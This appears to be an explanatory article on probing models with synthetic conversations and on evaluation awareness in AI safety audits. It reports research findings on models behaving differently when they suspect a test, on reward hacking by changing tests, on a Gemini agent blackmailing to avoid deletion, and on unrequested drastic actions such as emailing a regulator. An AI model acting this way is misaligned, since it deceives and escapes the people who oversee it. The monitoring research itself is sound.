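The best protection, where the property allows it, is to withhold the label from the simulator. If the kettle shop wants a probe for whether a customer is entitled to a refund, the simulator can write the opening message without being given the label. The researcher can then pair each message with two order records, one inside the refund period and one outside it. The customer's wording is identical under both labels, so the floor, meaning the accuracy achievable from the wording alone, is exactly 50%.

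Age is harder, since a simulator given no information about the customer's age will write nothing that reveals it. The researcher can at least supply a fact instead of the label, such as the wedding present from 1974, and give the younger customer the same fact with the year 2014. But a classifier that counts characters will soon learn that years beginning with "19" indicate older customers, so the test conversations should use a different kind of fact, such as a first job in a typing pool.

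Conversations with different labels should also be paired by topic, task and approximate length, and both members of a pair should go into the same half of the data. Otherwise the probe may only detect the topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that topics also differ between groups of real people. In PRISM, younger users talked more about looking for work and older users more about elections. Matching removes this real difference, so a probe may be less accurate on matched pairs than it would be in use. This is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether the model represents age rather than an interest in elections.

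Before training any probe, the team should calculate the wording floor on the same split of the data, both for the user's messages alone and for the whole conversation. It should try more than one set of simple features, because a low floor may only reflect poor features. In Garg's reanalysis of a model trained on the board game Othello, a classifier predicted what was on a square with an accuracy of 0.62, using only the square's position and the number of moves so far. A linear probe seemed to do well by comparison, at 0.74. But when the classifier was also given who had last placed a disc on each square, its accuracy rose to 0.80, higher than the probe's.

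If the floor is close to 1, it is better to write new conversations than to argue about the small difference that remains. If the floor is lower, the team can train a classifier on the word counts and activations together to see how much the activations add, which is called conditional probing. It can also check the labels of the conversations that the word-count classifier gets wrong, then count how many of the correctly labeled ones the probe gets right.

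The next step is to train on one generator's conversations and test on another's, in both directions, calculating the floor each time. Garg's test ran in only one direction. The result to look for is the one seen with the true and false statements, where the floor falls sharply but the probe's accuracy doesn't. Generators from different companies are preferable, but the age conversations suggest that they may still produce the same stereotypes.

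Testing whether the probe works on people requires data from real users. Chen and colleagues ran an initial test with 19 participants, and the probes were right 78% of the time after six turns. There are now larger datasets in which users reported their own attributes, including PRISM, the Community Alignment Dataset and *ThoughtTrace* (2026). Each person's conversations have to be on the same side of the train-test split, as they were in Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues' experiments, or the probe can succeed by recognising individuals.

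Scores on such data will be much lower. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes directly on real conversations, the best F1 scores were around 70 out of 100 for two equally large groups. This may be partly because one conversation often doesn't reveal much. When Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model, guessed seven attributes of PRISM's users from the text, it did better on only two of them than a program that always names the most common group. The highest possible accuracy with real users may therefore be well below 1, and a modest accuracy can still be most of what the text allows.

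## Testing detectors trained on synthetic conversations on real ones

A probe has to beat the wording floor to show that a model represents something, such as its user's age. But a company may only want a detector that flags certain conversations as they happen, and that detector can rely on wording. Suppose the kettle shop wants to flag customers who report a dangerous fault. If these customers usually write "smoke" or "shock", a probe that detects only those words could still be useful, even though it reveals little about the model.

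But as in the grandchildren example, the cues may be much rarer in real conversations than in synthetic ones, so the shop has to test its detector on real customers' messages.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each conversation a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Most studies report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

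AUROC = P(dangerous scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose the detector gives three customers with dangerous kettles scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three with harmless complaints scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each dangerous case with each harmless one makes nine pairs. The customer at 0.9 outscores all three harmless ones, and the customers at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases in reverse.

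### The most favourable case: high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise situations where a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The training data was about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. Because Llama computes its activations anyway, running the probe took about a million times less computation than having another language model read each conversation.

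When the team simply asked GPT-4o for examples, a few words were enough to reveal the stakes. So they first had it invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same domain and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a text for each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible in language, tone, style and length. It also rated the stakes of each text and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The team discarded texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Finally, they trained a classifier on word counts and removed the texts that relied most on words like "crisis" and "minor".

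Some leakage probably remained. The paper reports that the word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, but it isn't clear whether this was measured before or after the last step.

The team tested the probes on six outside datasets:

- chats with an assistant that include harmful requests
- prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers
- conversations between doctors and patients
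- transcribed medical reports
- social media posts about mental health
- ToolACE, a collection of conversations in which an assistant uses tools

The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916 on the outside datasets, compared with over 0.99 on unseen synthetic texts. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic texts as the probe did much worse on the outside datasets. So the probe had learned something beyond word counts that carried over from GPT-4o's writing to people's.

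This is the best evidence that synthetic training can produce a detector for human text, but the test was easier than real use. ToolACE is itself synthetic, and the medical reports and social media posts in the test data are unlike what people type to a returns assistant. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels rather than to detect high stakes. When the team labelled 20 examples per dataset by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. The agreement with GPT-4o is reassuring about the labels, but the disagreement within the team shows that the concept is vague. The team also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, which a deployed detector would have to score.

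The AUROC also overstates how usable the probe is. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes cases raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 real conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 98% in the test sets, where half the examples were high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases.

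In their own summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled real examples from the target dataset raised the detectors' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. Starting from the synthetic data was still better than training on the 256 real examples alone. Synthetic data is therefore a useful supplement to labelled data for a team that can label a few hundred real conversations.

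### Replies that the monitored model didn't write

Training data is harder to obtain for detecting deception than for detecting high stakes, because deception depends on what the model is doing as it writes, whereas stakes depend on the situation the user describes. Replies are on-policy if the monitored model wrote them and off-policy if they came from elsewhere, usually another model. Replies from a model prompted to lie are an intermediate case, since the model writes them itself but not for the reasons that might make it lie in real use.

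Whether the model wrote the assistant's messages or is reading another model's hardly matters for a probe that detects something about the user, because the model reads the user's messages in both cases. It could matter a great deal for a probe that detects deception. If the kettle shop's assistant falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, its activations may reflect an intention to mislead. If it reads the same sentence in another model's conversation, its activations may reflect only that the sentence is false or that the speaker seems untrustworthy.

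Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, compared probes trained on replies generated in different ways, covering eight behaviours. The effect of the generation method varied greatly by behaviour. Changing the domain generally reduced the probes' performance more than changing who wrote the replies. If on-policy replies from the right domain aren't available, off-policy replies from that domain are a better choice than on-policy replies from a different one. For example, a kettle shop would do better to train a probe on another model's conversations about returns than on its own assistant's conversations about travel.

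Kirch and colleagues predict that probes for deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) will fail in real monitoring. They could not test this directly because natural examples of either are too rare. Instead, they used situations that gave the model an incentive to misbehave without instructing it to. For behaviours they could test both ways, probes that transferred from off-policy replies to these situations also tended to transfer to natural on-policy replies. The deception and sandbagging probes, however, transferred poorly to these situations. The prediction is plausible, but it extrapolates from a few other behaviours, most of them easier to recognise.

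### Does visibility explain which probes transfer?

One explanation that fits both studies is that a probe transfers well if the property is visible in the text and the training set covers the domains where the probe will be used. A patient's chest pain is visible in the text, whereas a lie often looks exactly like a true statement. McKenzie and colleagues also included medical topics in their training data.

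The results for the individual test sets mostly support this. Many of the probe's misses on ToolACE occurred because the stakes depended on where the assistant was deployed. Looking up a share price is usually routine, but it is risky for an agent that supplies prices to traders. Tool use was also missing from the training topics, so the ToolACE results don't establish which of the two problems matters more.

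The difference in vocabulary between a test set and the training data was a poor predictor of the probe's performance. McKenzie and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the word frequencies of each test set and those of the synthetic texts. The divergence was 0.82 for the prompts written to provoke harmful answers and 1.77 for the chats with an assistant, yet the probe did worse on the prompts (0.90) than on the chats (0.95). The prompts often depended on cultural knowledge, and even the human reviewers frequently disagreed about them.

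Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested coverage more directly. The study trained probes for three properties: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and there were 14 test sets, each representing a different kind of conversation. To measure how quickly a probe learns, Checkervarty fitted a curve to its AUROC after *n* training examples:

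AUROC(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

where *L* is the starting level, *U* the level the curve approaches, and *k* its steepness. When *n* equals *m*, the fraction is half of *U* − *L*, so *m* is the number of examples needed for half of the total gain.

| | High stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for half the gain, overall | 22 | 22 | 164 |
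| Examples for half the gain, training only on the kind tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on others, generated conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same, conversations from the test sets' sources | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Probes for all three properties learn any single kind of conversation about equally easily. Probes for instruction-following need far more data than probes for the other two properties because training on one kind of conversation helps them little with the others. For example, an assistant can fail to follow an instruction by refusing, repeating its previous answer or contradicting a document it was given, and a probe trained only on refusals doesn't detect the other two failures.

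Anyone who compares the reply with the request can see all of these failures, so visibility alone isn't enough for a detector to transfer. The property must also appear in much the same way across domains, or the training set must include each way it can appear. In the bottom two rows, generated conversations made transfer between kinds of conversation look easier than conversations from the outside sources did, perhaps because a generator's different kinds of conversation resemble one another more than real ones do.

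High-stakes probes trained on 590 generated examples had AUROCs of 0.84–0.90 when the generator's prompt only defined the concept, and 0.93–0.95 when it also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. But on ToolACE the average was only 0.82 even with the description, while probes trained on examples from ToolACE itself ranked its cases almost perfectly. The activations evidently contained the information about stakes, but probes trained on generated conversations didn't learn to extract it. Generating more of the same data wouldn't help, because performance levels off too low as generated examples are added.

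Not all of Checkervarty's outside conversations are natural, though. Many of the harmful replies and failures to follow instructions were made from templates or rewritten by a language model, so a probe trained on them may reach a nearly perfect score partly by recognising how they were produced. The study also used examples from the test sets' sources to decide when to stop training, even for the probes trained only on generated data.

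### Matching the length and course of a conversation

A detector can fail on real conversations that are much longer than its training conversations, even if the topics match. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse detectors for Google's assistant. Some simple probes that worked on short inputs missed nearly all the relevant requests in very long ones. Probes that average over the whole input are especially vulnerable, because a 50-token request among 900,000 tokens of program code makes up less than 0.01% of the average. Changing how the probe combines its scores, for example by averaging over short stretches and taking the highest result, solved much of the problem without training on long inputs, but the probes also needed diverse training data to generalize broadly.

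A property can also appear at different points in different conversations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe on conversations generated by GPT-4o, about 100 in which someone was persuaded and 100 in which they weren't. They tested it on an older collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, labeled by whether the second person donated. The probe scored every conversation after each turn.

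On a separate set of model-written conversations, the probe's AUROC was low until the last turns and then rose to 1, because the simulated listeners held out until the end and then gave in. On the human conversations, it peaked around turns 8 to 12 out of 20, when people usually announced their decision. The probe got worse afterwards, as the pair discussed practicalities and said goodbye. In one conversation, a friendly "Have a nice day!" from someone who had refused to donate raised the probe's estimate that they had been persuaded. A team that had tested the probe only on synthetic conversations would have chosen to use its estimates from the last turns, where it works poorly on human conversations.

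This test has a flaw that could inflate the scores. Too few people in the charity conversations had refused, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more refusals. Because only the unpersuaded examples included model-written text, a probe could partly separate the two groups by recognising a model's style. However, that style should be recognisable at every turn, so it doesn't easily explain why the AUROC peaked mid-conversation.

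The same team tried to infer the listener's personality, with mixed results. No method was consistently best across the five traits tested. This fits the visibility explanation, since a short chat about a donation contains little evidence of how conscientious somebody is.

Detectors of properties that are visible in the text can also transfer poorly. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, built probes to detect personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Phone numbers and addresses are easy to see in a message, but transfer from synthetic to real messages still depended heavily on the type of probe. The most successful probes used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire was evaluating its own method, but it tested the probes on real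 users' messages, which few other studies have done.

### Giving the probe less to learn from

If a probe fails because it has learned peculiarities of its training set, restricting what it can learn might help. Llama 3.2-3B has 3,072 activations at each layer, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples has more weights than examples. It can fit almost any set of labels, whether or not it detects the intended property.

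Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reduced these activations to three numbers. For deception, they had the model answer ten questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers, which gave one point per character, and found the directions in which the points varied most. With *z* as the average activations over a new reply, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ as the three main directions, the probe's score before conversion to a probability is

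*w*₁(*z*·*u*₁) + *w*₂(*z*·*u*₂) + *w*₃(*z*·*u*₃) + *b*

so training has to set only four numbers. The directions come from the characters and not from the training dataset, which should leave out many of that dataset's peculiarities.

The pair tested this on five deception datasets and five datasets of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, training probes on one dataset and testing them on another. For most pairs of datasets, the three-number probes transferred better than probes on the full activations. They sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, which would be expected if the full probes relied on peculiarities of that dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The persona directions helped most between the groups. This again suggests that a property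 can take several forms, and that a probe trained on one form may not detect the others well.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a similar result for another way of choosing directions. Its probes used only a few of the main directions of variation in the training data itself, and they performed nearly as well on three unseen deception datasets as probes trained on the target data.

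Neither result overturns the prediction about deception probes. Mahadik and Skapars used two small models and test sets of 22 to 201 examples, and none of their tests involved deception that arose in ordinary use. A team can try the method alongside an ordinary probe with little extra effort, but should adopt it only if it outperforms that probe on the team's own real conversations.

### Splitting the data

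A team can organise its data so that the final score measures transfer. For the detector of dangerous faults, the kettle shop could use three sets of conversations:

| Step | Conversations | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One company's model writes customers with faulty kettles and toasters | The probe's weights |
| Selection | Another company's model writes customers with faulty heaters and irons | The layer, the type of probe and when to stop training |
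| Reporting | Real customers, with labels assigned by people | Nothing |

Selecting a probe on conversations from the training generator would favour the one that had best learned that generator's patterns. If the team selected on the real conversations instead, the final score would be too high, because they would keep the probe that happened to suit those customers. If the shop has plenty of labelled real conversations, it can set some aside for selection, as McKenzie and colleagues did for four of their six sources, and report the score on the rest.

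*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* follows a similar principle with a mixture of synthetic conversations and real traffic. No prompt appears in more than one split. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for selection and testing came from another. Coding requests appeared only in the test set. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the selection data. Often another of the 100 would have done much better on the test data, but choosing it for that reason would have made the estimate unrealistic, since a company can't choose its probe by its performance on traffic that hasn't arrived yet.

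The shop needs to set the alarm threshold on real conversations, because scores can be higher or lower on them than on synthetic ones even if the detector still ranks them well. This requires few labels when the property is rare. If one customer in a thousand reports a dangerous fault, nearly all alarms at a 1% alarm rate are false, so the shop can run the detector on a batch of unlabelled conversations and set the threshold at the score that the top 1% exceed. This batch should be separate from the reporting set.

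The report should give both the AUROC and the share of dangerous cases caught at that threshold, separately for each kind of conversation, because an average can hide a failure like the one on ToolACE. Labelling only the flagged conversations would show how many alarms were right but not how many dangerous cases the detector missed. Even with 100 confirmed dangerous cases, a catch rate of 43% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

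The comparison should also include a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations. If it catches as many dangerous kettles as the probe, the shop can use the classifier and doesn't need access to the model's activations. If the detector looks for something in the assistant's behaviour instead of the customer's situation, the replies in the reporting set must come from the assistant that the shop will monitor.

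## Testing whether the evaluated model recognises the simulation

A simulator artifact can change how the evaluated model behaves even when it doesn't make the task easier or give away a label. Suppose a simulated customer pesters the kettle shop's returns assistant for a refund that the rules forbid. A real customer might make the same demand with the same facts, but if the simulated messages are unusually tidy, the model behind the assistant may recognise that the shop is testing it and follow the rules more strictly than it would with a real customer.

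Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gives an example from Mythos 5. In a simulated pharmacy, the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, queued for automatic dispensing with no pharmacist on duty. It called this "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning, considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be, and decided to raise the alarm but not intervene. That may also be the right choice in a real pharmacy, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model would make it there.

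The size of the resulting error depends on two things. Say the returns assistant grants a forbidden refund in 10% of conversations when it takes the customer for real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones, the measured rate is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%, and the real rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. In general, if the conversations are otherwise alike,

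measured rate − real rate = (*a* − *a*′) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *a* and *a*′ are the shares of simulated and real conversations in which the model suspects a test, *m*₁ is its rate of misconduct when it does, and *m*₀ its rate when it doesn't. There is no error if the model is equally suspicious in real use, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. If suspicion makes it behave worse, the test overstates the problem.

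Most studies instead measure whether a transcript looks real to a judge, which is easier but gives only indirect evidence about any of the four quantities.

### How Petri plays the user

Anthropic released Petri, its tool for automated safety audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing what to test, such as whether a returns assistant will invent a rule to get rid of an angry customer. An auditor model then writes the tested model's system prompt (its standing instructions), makes up tools for it, and plays the user. The auditor also writes the tools' outputs, so if the tested model looks up an order, the auditor invents the order. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs,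 a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

The user's messages are not the only thing that can reveal to a model that it is being audited. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the auditor could also invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results. They call awareness that comes from such flaws environment-driven, and awareness that comes from the situation itself task-driven. For example, a model that finds evidence of a crime in its first hour at a fictional company may suspect a test even if the user's messages seem natural.

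Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a realism classifier, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's turns before the tested model sees it. If a turn seems implausible, the classifier flags it for a rewrite. It has to ignore cues that the test requires, such as compromising information in an audit for blackmail, and it sometimes flags too much or too little. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to include specific names and places and to make the opportunities for misconduct less obvious.

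On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. If the two reductions were independent, they would combine to about 51%, so the changes seem to remove mostly different cues. The team developed both changes from cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test, and had no concrete evidence of how much they reduce unstated suspicion.

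Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar, except that several models took less unprompted initiative. After reading the transcripts, the team thought this was probably because some models had missed the bait, which now came later and among mundane material. A more realistic audit can therefore find less misconduct because the bait is easier to miss.

### The realism win rate

A model can suspect a test without writing so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore had a judge model compare audits with real use. The judge reads one transcript of each kind and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate is

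number of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic / number of pairs

A judge that can't tell the two transcripts apart gives a win rate of about 50%, and one that always identifies the audit gives 0%. If the judge gave each transcript a fixed score for how much it resembled a test, the win rate would be 1 minus the AUROC of those scores.

Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme used this measure to test whether better user messages make an audit more realistic. They showed a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, many real opening messages from WildChat, each with a short description, so it could write a message to fit a new description. They then let the auditor request user messages from this model in audits for sycophancy. For comparison, they used 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

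The generator raised the win rate of the audits' first messages from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable, but it didn't improve the win rate of whole transcripts. Similarly, in the earlier result for telecom customers, a classifier did far better on whole conversations than on single messages.

To see why, the researchers examined the judge's reasoning when it had correctly spotted the audit. With the generator, the reasoning mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But it still mentioned the harmful subject matter and the neat narrative arc, in which a user supposedly in crisis moves through it in orderly steps while probing the assistant's reasoning.

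The judge's errors help to separate these two reasons. When it mistook a real conversation for the audit, it often cited harmful subject matter but rarely a neat arc. Real people do bring up dangerous subjects, so removing those subjects from audits would make the audits less representative. The neat arc looks like an artifact of the simulator. However, the judge's stated reasons may not be what decided its answer, so the next step would be to have the auditor plan messier conversations and measure the win rate again.

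### Real materials in coding audits

Kissane and colleagues had more success with coding. In five scenarios, the simulated user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no fix could pass. This tested whether the model would reward hack, meaning satisfy the letter of the task but not its spirit, in this case by changing the test. Letting the auditor copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and program code raised the average win rate against real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 4.6% to 32.8%.

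The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, but the experiment is too small to show that the less realistic audits were accurate. With 50 audits per condition, a true difference of ten or even nearly twenty percentage points could go undetected. The judge still spotted the audit in two-thirds of the pairs, so the tested model may have been suspicious in both conditions. The older Sonnet 3.7 reward hacked slightly more in the more realistic audits, again with large uncertainty.

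Real materials helped little when the scenario itself was strange. In one scenario, the tested model received alerts that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, and the win rate was near 0% even with the materials. Rewriting the seed instruction in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. When the judge, Sonnet 4.5, compared real transcripts with one another, it also tended to mistake similar conversations, the harmful WildChat chats, for tests.

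Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used ordinary tasks so that the task itself would not reveal the simulation. They had a model summarise the tasks in the institute's own Claude Code sessions, then ran the same tasks through a version of Petri with a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's. Models that compared the simulated sessions with the real ones performed close to chance. Most were right less than half the time, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. However, the models could recognise the test in scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes.

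This success may not last as models improve. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) began audits with the first user messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the better of two new methods, the win rate was below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whereas an accuracy of 62% corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The two studies used different sessions and set-ups, but the newer models are probably better at spotting a simulation.

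### How far to trust the win rate

Menon tested the measure with ten Petri transcripts and ten from WildChat, and found that the result depends on the order in which the judge reads them. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the Petri transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second than when they came first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet wrote that one transcript read "like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but took it for genuine research when it came second.

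Menon recommends showing each pair in both orders, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't stop position bias from inflating the audit's win rate. Suppose a judge could always spot the audit, but ignored the content in 40% of pairs and picked whichever transcript came second. The audit would win 40% of the pairs in which it came second and none of the others, for a balanced win rate of 20%. A judge that chose by position alone would produce a win rate of 50%, which looks like perfect realism.

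Judges also answered differently when they saw one transcript at a time. When rating each from 0 to 10, neither judge gave any audit a higher average score than any real conversation, which predicts a win rate of 0% in paired comparisons. When the judges did compare pairs, with the order balanced, the win rate was 28–45% for Sonnet and 4.4–7% for Opus. A tested model sees only its own conversation, so the single ratings seem closer to its situation. However, Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests.

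Menon's study is small and covers two judges from one company, but it shows that a win rate of 32.8% means little unless the judge is named. Menon also used Kissane and colleagues' materials to make audits of shutdown and scheming scenarios. In a pilot run of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never ranked one of these audits above a real conversation, even when the audit was in the favoured second position. Win rates are more useful for comparing two versions of an audit when the judge and the real transcripts stay the same.

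### What the tested model notices

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the suspicions that a model writes down unprompted while working on a task as a lower bound on its awareness of being tested. They treat its success at picking out the audit, when told to look for one, as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can change independently. In coding audits, running the tested model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, such as Claude Code, raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the model wrote about being tested about as often as before.

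For Mythos 5, Anthropic tried to measure what lies between these bounds in three ways. It applied probes to the model's activations, translated activations into descriptions in words, and asked the model after each conversation how likely it was to have been a test. Audits built from real Claude Code sessions caused the least awareness. They were comparable to real use on the probes, but on the other two measures the model was still markedly more suspicious of them than of real use. A team that relied on the probes alone would therefore have concluded that these audits were good enough. The three measures correlated only weakly, so either they capture different kinds of awareness or some of them are poor.

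All the measures were higher for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, such as one in which the tested model is supposed to buy nuclear material. This need not invalidate an audit, because if the model would be just as suspicious in a real case, *a* and *a*′ are equal and the error disappears. Anthropic can't tell whether it would be, because it has no reliable source of real conversations with comparable stakes. There is a little evidence for milder cases. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful first messages from WildChat, the models wrote that they suspected a test about 1% of the time.

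### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding evaluation awareness reduced it. OpenAI points out that if a model behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it, it may misbehave wherever it believes nobody is. For example, a model that handles sensitive data might infer that nobody keeps logs.

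Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5 supports this only modestly. The team suppressed directions in the model's activations, much as Chen and colleagues added directions for a user's age or gender. Suppressing a direction derived from texts about agents that behave differently when watched made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Suppressing two other test-related directions had smaller and less consistent effects. The team also suppressed irrelevant directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This had comparable or smaller effects on misconduct, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations in any way.

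Ahlqvist and colleagues made the simulation more realistic instead of altering the model. In their method, critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises each turn the auditor drafts. The auditor then revises the turn, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table shows the results across about 149 seed instructions.

| Tested model | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
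|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The changes in behaviour in the last column, including the difference between GPT-5.5 and the other three models, may have little to do with whether the models recognised a test, because the refined audits also presented different temptations. They were longer and more gradual, and they hid harmful requests inside routine work. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but often went along with the hidden ones. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had consisted of drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could reach no human. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions. In terms of the formula,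 the method changed *m*₀ and *m*₁ as well as *a*.

When the team used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor try more approaches, its most concerning attempts were worse than what critique refinement typically produced, though less realistic. A team that only wants to know whether a failure can occur should probably use its computing for more attempts.

Recognition may even make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios, including one in which the model can blackmail an employee to avoid deletion. When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a scenario as artificial, the model behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall, but it misbehaved less when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. In one case it reasoned that the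 details were "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail. These are associations, and the team doesn't claim that the interpretation caused the behaviour. If it did, *m*₁ − *m*₀ can be positive or negative even within one model, and a test may not give even an upper or lower limit on misconduct in real use.

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite another study of Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the environments were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. Since both changed, the result doesn't show which one caused the drop.

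The kettle shop can test the effect of its simulator's artifacts more directly by varying only the style of the messages. It could write each customer's messages in two versions, one in the simulator's polished style and one in the style of real customers, with the same facts, demands and order of events. If the assistant grants forbidden refunds equally often in both, the style is probably harmless for measuring forbidden refunds. The shop would need about 430 conversations in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 5% and 10%. The test also covers only the artifacts that the shop thought to change. Replaying recorded conversations avoids more of them, because real users wrote the messages.

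## Replaying recorded conversations instead of simulating users

A team that has recorded conversations with real users can test a new assistant without a user simulator. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new assistant write the next reply. A person wrote every user message in the remaining text, called a conversation prefix, so the prefix contains no simulator artifacts.

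*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used such prefixes to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. The paper calls this method deployment simulation, but it simulates a model's release rather than its users.

### From prefixes to a forecast

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the team picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply under conditions meant to match those in ChatGPT. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, GPT-5 graded the replies using a fixed prompt, and the share that showed the misbehaviour became the forecast. After the release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4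 and compared the resulting rates with the forecasts.

The forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. One category is "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web.

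The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the results may not hold for those.

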